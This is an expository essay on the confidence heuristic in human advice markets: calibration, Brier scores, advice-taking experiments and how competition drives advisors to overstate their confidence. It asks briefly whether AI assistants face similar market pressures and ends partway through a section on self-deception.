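# The confidence heuristic in human advice markets as a precedent for AI assistants

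## Advice markets, confidence and calibration

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is more often right. Psychologists have studied it mostly in experiments, with fictional financial advisors and eyewitnesses, and with strangers making guesses about photographs. When people choose among advisors, one who sounds more confident than their record warrants may win customers from one who is more candid about doubt. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also give advice, and their makers compete for users, so human advice markets may be a guide to how the heuristic affects AI assistants.

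An advisor here is any person or system that gives others a judgment to act on, such as a stockbroker, a physician or a newspaper columnist who predicts elections. An advice market is a setting in which people choose among advisors and reward them with money, attention or continued use. Readers, for example, reward a columnist partly with their time.

### How an advice market works

In an advice market, buyers judge advisors, usually before any of the advice has proved right or wrong. Sellers notice what buyers like and adapt to it. The outcomes may or may not become known, and buyers then stay with their advisor or leave.

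How well an advice market works depends heavily on whether buyers learn how the advice turned out. Advisors who oversell will lose customers if buyers find out quickly and act on what they learn, but if buyers don't find out, the advisor's incentive is simply to be chosen. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that many professional advisors are rewarded when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Advisors may not learn much from outcomes either. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that long practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but that everyday feedback tends to be "spotty, delayed, and biased", and some kinds of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy.

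The buyer's difficulty starts earlier, at the moment of purchase. People seek advice because they lack knowledge, and they would need that same knowledge to tell good advice from bad. For example, a patient who could reliably spot a wrong diagnosis would have little need for a doctor.

Economists call a good a credence good if the buyer often cannot verify its quality even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* credits Michael Darby and Edi Karni with introducing the term in 1973, and gives as one example a taxi ride in an unknown city, where the passenger knows that she has arrived but not whether the driver took an unnecessarily long route. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) include the services of doctors, lawyers, car mechanics and financial advisors, since these sellers all know more than the customer before the sale and often still do afterwards.

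Advice varies in how easily clients can check it. A forecast of rain for tomorrow is easy to check by tomorrow night. A recommendation to replace a car's gearbox is close to a pure credence good, because nobody can see how long the old gearbox would have lasted. A share tip falls in between, because the share price is public but a client would need a long run of tips to tell skill from luck.

Nyarko, Schotter and Sopher (2005), in *On the informational content of advice*, set up laboratory markets in which participants bid for advice after seeing a demographic profile of each "expert" who offered it. Bidders paid significantly more for raw data than for advice. They did not agree on who the best advisors were, although economists' advice had the highest average price. With so little information, some buyers seem to have relied on a credential. Expressed confidence is a similar cue, which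 buyers can read at once and advisors can produce with almost no effort.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure an advisor claims to be or sounds, in numbers, words or manner, which may differ from how sure they feel. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the advisor's judgments match what turns out to be true. Calibration is how well expressed confidence matches accuracy. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence should turn out to be true. An advisor is overconfident when their expressed confidence is higher than their accuracy warrants.

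Suppose two advisors tell clients whether particular shares will rise or fall over the coming month, and each is right 65% of the time. The cautious one states 65% confidence in every call and is perfectly calibrated, while the bold one states 95% and is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A client who counts only right and wrong calls will see no difference between them except that the bold one sounds much surer.

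The usual measure of the difference is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. In the form given in *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), it is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. For the two share advisors, the event is "this call is right", which gives the following.

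| Advisor | Stated confidence | Squared gap when right | Squared gap when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| Bold | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3175 |

The last column weights each squared gap by how often it occurs. The cautious advisor scores 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275, and the bold one scores 0.65 × 0.0025 + 0.35 × 0.9025 = 0.3175. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and would double these figures.

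Yates also gives a formula that shows where the difference comes from. If a forecaster always states the same probability *c*, and the event happens with frequency *d*, the score is

*d*(1 − *d*) + (*c* − *d*)²

With *d* at 0.65, both advisors have the same first term, 0.2275. The second term is zero for the cautious advisor and 0.30² = 0.09 for the bold one, so overconfidence accounts for the whole gap between their scores. The gap is large enough that someone who said "50%" about every call would beat the bold advisor, scoring 0.25 against 0.3175.

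A client who sees only one outcome will usually get the opposite impression. Suppose both advisors make the same calls, and 65% of those calls are right. The bold advisor scores better by 0.12 on each right call and worse by 0.48 on each wrong one. After three calls, the chance that the bold advisor is still ahead has dropped to about 27%. The evidence against overconfidence therefore builds up fairly fast, but only for a client who comes back, remembers what each advisor said, and scores them in roughly this way.

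An advisor can be well calibrated without knowing much. The cautious advisor is perfectly calibrated but gives clients no hint about which calls deserve more trust. A third advisor might say 80% on half the calls and 50% on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated and right 65% of the time overall, but scores better, at 0.205, because the stated confidence now shows which calls are more likely to be right. Forecasting researchers call this ability to separate likelier cases from less likely ones resolution, and Yates thought that research had focused on calibration at its expense.

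Resolution is why it can be reasonable to prefer confident advisors. Brier remarked that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%, and a client is right to prefer an advisor who can honestly give them. But a client who hears "95%" cannot tell from the number alone whether the advisor's confidence is justified. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell on only about half of the occasions when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. He expected scoring to correct this, and wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". That holds in a weather service that scores its forecasts, but in most advice markets nobody scores the advice.

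Psychologists who study credibility often use "calibration" more loosely than forecasters do. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a well-calibrated advisor is confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which has as much to do with resolution as with matching percentages to frequencies. The Brier example illustrates forecasters' stricter sense.

### How experiments measure the influence of advice

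Most laboratory work on advice uses the judge-advisor system, a design that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces to Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in 1995. A participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The researcher measures how much the participant's estimate changed.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students in Israel estimated the dates of fifteen historical events from the previous 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, they saw each question again with their own first answer and the answer of an "advisor", which the computer drew at random from 50 estimates collected in an earlier study. They then answered again, with a small cash bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. They were not told the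 correct dates during the experiment.

The standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they gave the two opinions equal weight. In Yaniv's sample question, the student's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. If the student settles on 1885, the estimate has moved 20 years out of a possible 75, for a weight of 0.27. The measure makes sense only when the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, as it did in more than 95% of Yaniv's cases.

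The average weight in that study was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. This made their estimates less accurate. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who split the difference between 1905 and 1830 would have been within two years of the truth, while the one who stopped at 1885 was sixteen years out. More generally, Yaniv found that people gained from advice, but less than they could have. His explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's. If that is right, it also suggests why confidence should matter so much, since it is often the listener's only sign of how strong the advisor's reasons are.

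Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, report that average weights on advice of 0.2 to 0.3 are common in this literature. They caution that an average can mislead, because a mean of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice or from one in which a quarter of the people adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. They model advice-taking as a choice among ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising. The average weight is still in general use, and Helmer, Ventura and colleagues meta-analyze experiments of this type in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*.

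The weight people give to advice varies, and they will move a long way toward it when they have reason to think the advisor knows more. Sah and colleagues asked participants to guess people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and told them that their advisor had seen the whole body. The average weight of advice in their first experiment was 0.71.

Sah and colleagues deliberately used fictional advisors in that experiment so they could vary confidence independently of accuracy. Real advisors who express more confidence are often also more accurate, so a participant who follows them may be reasoning well. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers created advisors who were highly confident or not, and correct or not, in all four combinations.

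Weight of advice measures how far a given advisor moves a listener, but participants in these experiments mostly do not pick their advisor. Researchers studying advice markets therefore have to test separately whom people would choose or hire.

### Where the term comes from

In 1996, J. Frank Yates and three colleagues studied probability forecasts from what they called the consumer's perspective and conjectured that people prefer forecasters who make extreme confidence judgments. One of those colleagues, Paul Price, later tested the idea with Eric Stone. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) found that students tended to prefer an overconfident financial advisor to a reasonably well-calibrated one, and proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic". Wake Forest University had already publicized the finding in *WFU study finds preference for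 overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) trace the term "confidence heuristic" to a 1995 theoretical paper by J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen. Psychologists commonly credit it to Price and Stone, who used it slightly later and, according to Pulford and colleagues, did not know of the earlier use.

Thomas and McFadyen's older version of the heuristic applies to people who want the same thing but hold different information. Pulford and colleagues illustrate it with two friends choosing between restaurants, one of whom has heard a reliable report of both. If people express confidence in proportion to what they know, both friends get a better meal when the less informed one defers to the more confident one. Thomas and McFadyen proved that under such conditions the heuristic leads to the best joint decision. This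 result does not extend to a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last another five years, because the dealer's interests differ from the customer's. Pulford and colleagues expect the customer to discount the promise for that reason.

In advice markets, the interests of advisor and client only partly align. A financial advisor wants the client to prosper, up to a point, but also wants to keep the client. Price and Stone's participants had no obvious reason to suspect either advisor of salesmanship. Most real clients are probably less trusting than that, but less wary than they would be when buying a used car. The original theory does not cover advisors who gain from being believed, so how much clients still rely on the heuristic in that case is an empirical question.

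### The question about AI assistants

An AI assistant is an advisor in the sense used above, and its users are often in the same position as the motorist at the garage. People usually ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, or what a clause in a lease means, because they do not know, and they may never find out whether the answer was right. All four parts of an advice market have counterparts here. Users form a view of the assistant from how it answers. Developers adjust it, partly in response to what users like. Some answers are tested quickly, as when a program runs or crashes, but many are never tested. Users then keep the assistant or switch to another.

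There are also reasons to doubt the parallel. Human advisors who overstate their confidence have usually learned to do so from clients or are inclined to by temperament, whereas an assistant's manner comes from training that its developer controls and can measure. A large company can test an assistant on thousands of questions with known answers before signing a contract, which no patient can do with a doctor. Whether confidence helps assistants succeed as it helps human advisors depends on how large these differences are and how often users or developers check the answers.

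## Why people choose the more confident advisor

The evidence closest to an advice market comes from experiments that ask people which advisor they would hire. Price and Stone asked college students to choose between two advisors who were right equally often, but one sounded more confident.

### Price and Stone's two advisors

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone describe three experiments in which students read two fictional financial advisors' estimates of the chance that various stocks would go up. There were 24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University, where Stone taught. The "moderate" advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the "extreme" advisor was overconfident, but both made the same number of categorically correct judgments, meaning judgments on the right side of 50%. If a stock went up, for instance, estimates of 60% and 95% were both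 categorically correct.

Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. Wake Forest University reports that two thirds of them would rather hire that advisor. In a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, Wesson (2005) puts the majority at 74% and mentions that the students had feedback on the advisors' judgments. The university described the work about three years before it appeared in print, so the two figures may refer to different experiments.

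Both figures should be compared with 50%, the share that would have chosen the surer advisor if every student had been indifferent. If some students always chose the surer advisor and the rest chose at random, a two-thirds majority would require only a third of students to follow the heuristic, and 74% would require just under half. Or perhaps nobody was indifferent, and a sizable minority preferred the moderate advisor. Price and Stone considered whether this minority saw extreme confidence as a cover for ignorance, or moderation as a sign of honesty, but Wesson reports that they found no evidence for either idea. In either case, a two-thirds share gives the overconfident advisor twice as many clients as the moderate one for the same number of correct calls.

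The second and third experiments examined why students preferred the extreme advisor. Students thought this advisor was more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment they also credited the advisor with more correct calls, although both advisors had the same number. Both impressions were associated with a preference for the extreme advisor. Price and Stone's quantitative model, which captures the basic pattern of results, assumes that people infer both knowledge and accuracy from confidence. On this account, the students wanted an advisor who was often right and valued confidence only because they mistook it for a sign of accuracy.

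The miscount is troubling for an advice market because a client's memory is often the only record of past advice. But the link between impressions and preferences is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. Students who already liked an advisor may have remembered more correct calls than the advisor had made. Pulford and colleagues also point out that such research has typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake.

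### Why the heuristic can be reasonable

The students were wrong about these two advisors, but choosing the more confident advisor works well when advisors' confidence reflects what they know. Suppose half of all advisors are informed and give correct advice 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. Clients cannot tell which are which, but informed advisors sound confident 80% of the time and uninformed ones 30% of the time.

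Out of 100 pieces of advice, 55 will then sound confident, of which 40 come from informed advisors and 15 from uninformed ones. The other 45 will sound hesitant, and only 10 of those come from informed advisors. The share of confident advice that is right is

(40 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.5) ÷ 55 ≈ 79%

and the share of hesitant advice that is right is

(10 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.5) ÷ 45 ≈ 59%

A client who picked advice at random would be right 70% of the time. Following the more confident advisor raises that by about nine percentage points and takes almost no effort. Confidence helps much less when the client has other information. Someone who has watched two advisors make 24 calls each and get the same number right can learn little more from their tone, which is why the preference Price and Stone found for the more confident advisor looks like a mistake.

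The example assumes that informed advisors sound confident more often than uninformed ones. Thomas and McFadyen's proof relies on a similar assumption, which they attribute to a social norm of arguing only as confidently as one's information supports. Wesson notes that Thomas and McFadyen had in mind situations where people cannot simply lay out what they know, so listeners have to infer it from how they argue.

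Pulford and colleagues tested the theory with faces because most people would struggle to say why one photograph looks more like a suspect than another. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of a face and could not see their partner's. On the trials of interest, one student's composite strongly resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them. The partners talked for up to two minutes, then each wrote down an answer. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

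The student with the better composite prevailed on 61% of trials and the one with the worse composite on 32%. They disagreed on the other 7%. In a pilot study, people working alone with a poor composite picked the right face only 7% of the time. Students with the same poor composites picked it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. The better-informed students did slightly worse after talking, choosing the right face on 66% of trials, compared with 73% for people working alone with good composites. Some pairs compared their confidence openly. One student, whose partner was 75 to 80% sure, replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

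The second experiment used geometric shapes, which gave the students less to describe. They judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One student's target was close in size to one of the two, while the other's was halfway between them. Neither knew that their targets differed. The better-informed student prevailed on 86% of trials and the worse-informed one on 8%.

In the pilot for these shapes, people working alone were right 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. If both partners always went with the better-informed one's answer, each would earn an average of 0.905 × 40p + 0.095 × 20p, or about 38p a trial. If both went with the worse-informed one's answer, each would earn about 31p. If each stuck to their own answer, they would often disagree and would earn only about 20p. The students therefore gained a good deal by agreeing,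 and a further 7 or 8p by agreeing on the better-informed partner's answer.

The same pilot study shows that the heuristic can work without good calibration. With weak evidence, people were barely better than guessing, yet their confidence averaged 72% when they chose the right shape and 76% when they chose the wrong one. With strong evidence, their confidence averaged 88% when they were right. So the people who knew least were badly overconfident but still less confident than those who knew more. A listener comparing two people only needs the better-informed one to sound more confident, and can be misled when the other does.

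Pulford and colleagues expected confidence to come across better in person, where partners can see faces and hear tones of voice. In their third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others used an instant-messaging program. The better-informed student prevailed on 85% of trials, with no significant difference between the two channels. Students with strong evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who proposed first more often were more persuasive, even when their evidence was weak. Among students with weak evidence, those who were more dominant and less open to experience were also more persuasive.

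These results are consistent with the idea that knowledge makes people confident and confidence persuades others, but the researchers varied the evidence, not confidence itself. A student with a good composite could have persuaded a partner by describing the suspect's ears rather than by sounding confident. The payments also made holding out expensive, so some students may have agreed without being convinced. Other experiments suggest that confidence persuades people even without knowledge behind it. Wesson describes a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs adopted the more confident member's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. The pairs could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still adopted the more confident member's wrong answers more often than not.

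In Wesson's experiments, which used written phrases of varying confidence, people relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure themselves. This makes sense, because people who know little have the most to gain from finding someone who knows more. They are also the least able to notice when a confident answer is wrong.

### When uninformed advisors learn to sound confident

Unlike pairs who share their winnings, advisors who sell advice have a reason to bluff. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) found that competition makes their overconfidence worse. In the example above, an uninformed advisor who switches from a hesitant manner to a confident one joins a group that is right 79% of the time, but is still guessing. Clients cannot spot the change from manner alone.

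If many uninformed advisors sound confident, confidence loses its value as a cue. The table varies only how often uninformed advisors in the example sound confident.

| How often uninformed advisors sound confident | Confident advice that is right | Hesitant advice that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 59% |
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 69% | 77% |

At 80%, both groups of advisors sound confident equally often. Confident and hesitant advice are then each right 70% of the time, so a client might as well choose at random. The advisors are as accurate as before, but the informed ones can no longer show that they know more, and clients have lost the nine points they gained by listening for confidence.

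Confidence gradually becomes a less reliable signal as uninformed advisors bluff more often. When they sound confident half the time, confident advice is still more reliable by 14 points, so clients have good reason to keep following it, and bluffing stays profitable. Once uninformed advisors sound confident more often than informed ones, hesitant advice is more reliable, and clients who still prefer confidence do worse than those who ignore it.

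According to Wesson, Thomas and McFadyen noted that someone who knows about the norm can exploit it by arguing confidently from poor information, though they may eventually lose their reputation if they do so habitually. They also noted that a person with good information but little self-confidence can undersell it. This may describe some of the students in Pulford and colleagues' first experiment who had strong evidence but gave way to their partners.

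### Hesitant advisors and uncertain advice

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons thought that earlier researchers had conflated advisors' doubt about their own judgment with uncertainty about the event they were predicting. An advisor who begins a prediction with "I am not sure, but" is expressing self-doubt, while one who gives the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning is expressing uncertainty about the game and may be quite sure of the figure. Without this distinction, the research can seem to show that people dislike uncertainty and that an honest advisor has to hide it to keep clients. Daniel Kahneman made a version of that claim in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) contrasts his claim with Gaertig and Simmons's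 experiments.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested reactions to unsure advisors and to uncertain advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Many of the studies asked people to predict the results of upcoming sports games using advice based on betting markets. Some advisors said they were not sure and others did not. Separately, some gave a definite prediction, while others gave a probability, said that one team was "more likely" to win, or gave a range, such as a combined score between 197 and 217 points in a basketball game. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

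Advisors who said they were not sure got lower ratings, as the confidence heuristic would predict. But advisors who gave probabilities or ranges did as well as those who made definite predictions, or better. When participants chose directly between two advisors, most tended to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. However, people disliked hearing "probably" from an otherwise confident advisor. Perhaps they hear "probably" as the advisor losing confidence and "more likely" as a statement about the teams. The difference in wording is small, so advisors could easily get it wrong.

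People risk nothing when they rate an advisor, so it matters whether they will follow uncertain advice when money is at stake. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. Ten of the studies used sports, one used deaths from COVID-19 and one used other people's survey answers. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, say 45. Half of them also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's.

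In all but one of the 12 studies, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the advice, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held whether or not participants had information about the advisor's past performance, and whether the interval was wide or narrow. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two explanations. People who know the future is uncertain may find an advisor more credible for admitting it, and people whose own guess falls outside the interval may take that as a sign they are wrong.

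These results may not carry over to every market. Ten of the 12 studies used a statistical model as the advisor, and the researchers based the intervals on real data, so nobody was hedging to avoid blame. Participants were also choosing between the advice and their own guess, without a more confident advisor as an alternative. The direct choices in the 2018 studies did include a rival advisor, but again mostly in sports, where fans regularly see favorites lose.

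Gaertig and Simmons's findings also conflict with those of Price and Stone, whose moderate advisor gave probabilities too and still lost to the extreme one. This may be partly because Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions, while Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones. A client who hears only "57%" may take it as an expert reading of a close game, but the same number can look like a lack of knowledge next to another advisor's 90%. Rude (2023), in a talk on forecasting, suggested another way to reconcile the findings, based on the kind of uncertainty people think they face. A single figure should seem more credible when they think the answer is knowable, and a range when they think it depends on chance. Price and Stone's students may have thought that a good enough analyst could know which stocks would rise.

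### When high confidence looks like ignorance

An advisor can sound too sure to some listeners. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the heuristic predicts, but high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisors as more expert. This reversal appeared both when participants judged a single forecaster and when they chose between two, on topics including financial advice, product performance and sports.

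The effect disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. This exception is sensible because anyone can honestly be 95% sure that a heavy favorite will win, but an advisor who is 95% sure about next month's share price may not understand how share prices behave. The reflective participants seem to have considered how predictable the outcome was before judging the advisor's confidence.

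But being thoughtful is probably not enough to protect a client from an overconfident advisor. Price and Stone measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and in their third experiment students who scored higher seemed more likely to prefer the overconfident advisor. Pulford and colleagues measured need for cognition in two experiments and found no significant relationship with persuasion in either. Enjoying thinking is different from checking a first impression, and Palmeira and Heath's test measures something closer to checking. Their result still needs testing on paying clients, who may be less inclined to stop and reflect than study volunteers.

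Wesson describes a 1971 experiment by London, McSeveney and Tropper in which arguments made with medium confidence persuaded people more than those made with high or low confidence, and listeners became more antagonistic as the speaker grew surer. The experiment used a single legal case and only female participants, so it is weak evidence that medium confidence generally persuades best. Wesson's own experiments separated two reactions that could explain such a result. People thought more confident speakers were more competent, but liked them less when they were too confident. A client might care only about competence when choosing a surgeon, but also about likability when choosing a financial advisor for the next twenty years.

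Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisors could even lower their average confidence and seem more expert, as long as their confidence varied more. Clients who respond this way are looking for something like what forecasters call resolution, but they are still judging by appearances, so an advisor who varied their stated confidence at random could seem discerning until someone compared it with the results.

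Kahneman's claim is therefore too broad. People mark down advisors who seem not to know, but many treat a probability or a range as knowledge when the advisor states it firmly. An informed advisor can say "57%" without hesitation and lose little or nothing by it. But if an advisor has no idea what the odds are, the honest answer is "I am not sure", which participants consistently marked down.

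## How competition leads advisors to overstate their confidence

If clients prefer the more confident of two equally accurate advisors, the less confident one has an incentive to sound more certain. Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore tested whether advisors respond to this incentive and whether competition makes them exaggerate more. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports three experiments in which people tried to sell their advice in competition with other sellers, to a single customer, and in a market where some advisors were better than others.

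### Selling guesses about weight

Moore described the work at a psychology conference in 2009. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a New Scientist report on the talk, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

The advisors estimated a person's weight by giving percentages for different weight ranges. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives the example of an advisor who puts a 70% chance on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on the range to either side. A more confident advisor might put 100% on 170 to 179. Before paying, buyers saw each advisor's percentages but not the weight ranges, so they could tell how certain an advisor was but not whether the advisor thought the person was heavy or light.

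In this example both advisors have the same best guess, so a buyer who wants a single answer gains nothing by choosing the certain one. A scoring rule would discourage the exaggeration. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, an advisor who holds the 70-15-15 view can expect a score of 0.465 for reporting it and 0.60 for claiming certainty. An advisor who only wants to make a sale has no such reason to avoid exaggerating, unless buyers remember who was wrong.

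More confident advisors found more buyers from the start. Advisors gave more precise answers as the rounds went on, but Ariely notes that the answers did not become more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Rivalry, rather than practice, seems to have made the advisors increasingly confident, because the escalation disappeared when buyers had only one advisor and simply decided whether to buy. Radzevick and Moore found that advisors without rivals were still overconfident and that this helped them sell, but competition made the overconfidence worse.

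In their remaining experiment, Radzevick and Moore found that competition still drove overconfidence when advisors varied in quality. This was a useful test because buyers have little to go on except confidence when advisors are about equally good, and a market with real differences in skill might reward skill instead. Such differences may even give weaker advisors more reason to exaggerate, since candor would reveal that their advice is worse.

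### The confidence arms race

*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes a "confidence arms race" in which each politician tries to express more confidence than the other. The same logic applies to advisors. Once they have competitors, seeming worth the price is no longer enough, and each has to seem better than the others.

Suppose four advisors honestly think they have a 70% chance of being right, and buyers always choose the advisor who claims the most confidence, splitting evenly if there is a tie. If everyone says 70%, each advisor gets a quarter of the sales. One who says 75% gets all of them, until somebody else says 80%. Claims rise until everyone says 100% and each advisor is back to a quarter of the sales, but anyone who then returned to 70% would sell nothing. By contrast, an advisor with no competitors, whose customers will buy any advice given with more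 than 60% confidence, sells as much at 70% as at 100%.

Real buyers are less single-minded than those in this example, so the pressure to overstate confidence is weaker, but it persists as long as the more confident advisor gets more than an equal share of buyers. Moore and Bazerman point out that expressions of confidence are worthless as a guide once every advisor expresses maximum confidence.

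Competition can push forecasters to state more extreme probabilities even when buyers care only about results. According to LeCompte, who summarizes investment research, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler argued in a 2007 paper that this is rational for forecasters whose rewards depend partly on how accurate their rivals are. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and whoever gets the better score wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and each can expect half the prize. If one says 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The other can respond with 72%, and so on up to 100%. Once both say 100%, neither gains by lowering the forecast, because the more cautious forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen.

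The Brier score rewards honesty when each forecaster's pay depends only on their own score, but it no longer reliably does so when the best score wins a prize. *WOMAC* (2025), a paper on prediction competitions, adds that weaker experts can easily win such contests by luck, which may lead better experts to imitate them by skewing their own predictions. Publishing a ranking of advisors could therefore encourage exaggeration if clients look only at who came first.

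Advisors may also overstate their confidence to discourage competitors. Solda describes an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which people were more likely to state high confidence if it would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. A consultant who seems certain of winning a contract might scare off a better-qualified rival.

But competition does not always make advice worse. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins had experts compete to influence people acting as jurors. Game theory predicted that the jurors would learn nothing useful, but the experts told enough of the truth for jurors to make better decisions. The improvement was larger when experts faced penalties for lying or the threat that someone would check their statements. One difference from Moore's market is that his buyers chose an advisor before seeing any substantive advice, so they could not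 compare the advisors' claims.

Outside the laboratory, advisors can also make themselves seem more confident without committing to a number. Moore and Bazerman list speaking first, interrupting, a loud voice and an expansive posture among the common signals of confidence, all of which are easy to fake. They note that people competing for leadership often display these signals while avoiding specific promises. Joe Biden, for example, took less of a risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth. If an advisor says "95%", a long enough run of such predictions can reveal overconfidence, but there is no comparable way to score a loud voice or an expansive posture.

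In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, researchers from the university and the London School of Economics compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail, which is a reliable signal because only healthy birds can bear the burden. The comparison fits most advice markets poorly, because a weak advisor can sound certain as easily as a strong one if clients rarely discover mistakes.

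### Exaggeration that buyers punish

If advisors express confidence only because buyers want it, they should become more modest once buyers start to punish overconfidence. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2022) tested this prediction in four experiments and a survey of professional advisors.

Van Zant compared advisors with people who made judgments privately, for their own use. The advisors expressed more overconfidence, and continued to do so even after the people they advised had punished them for it. The private judgments provide a baseline that the weight-guessing markets lack. People are somewhat overconfident in private and more so when they advise others, and Radzevick and Moore's results suggest that competition increases overconfidence further.

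Van Zant concludes that advisors exaggerated their confidence to promote themselves. They were already overconfident in private, and they deliberately expressed even more confidence when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent was in their interest. Two other explanations, that advisors believed their own exaggerations or thought a firm answer would be more helpful, did not account for the results.

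Self-interested advisors may have kept overstating their confidence even when it hurt them because they believed confidence made them look competent and did not revise that belief after a few bad reactions. *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013) suggests another explanation, which is that people make overconfident statements in familiar situations where it helps them and may then carry the habit into similar situations where it does not. For example, a salesperson who has done well for years by sounding certain might do the same with the one client who dislikes it.

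If this is right, buyers who punish overconfidence will change advisors' behavior more slowly than a simple account of supply and demand implies. They can still change the market by leaving, because an advisor who never learns to be modest will eventually have few clients if enough of them find someone more candid and switch.

### Advisors who convince themselves

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly. An advisor who sincerely believes an exaggerated claim has no doubts to hide. Solda describes an experiment by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele in which people who expected an interview became more overconfident about their abilities.

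In that experiment, published in 2019, 288 participants took an intelligence test. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately stated the chance that they were among the top two in their group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The average was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the rest. Since only half of each group can be in the top two, a well-calibrated average would be about 50%. The prospect of a meeting therefore raised average overconfidence from roughly 8 percentage points to 12.

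The first result loses statistical significance without one participant in the comparison group, who gave a 5% chance. But the researchers repeated the comparison with another 400 people and found a slightly larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Together, the two experiments had 688 participants and are fairly good evidence that the effect is real, though modest.

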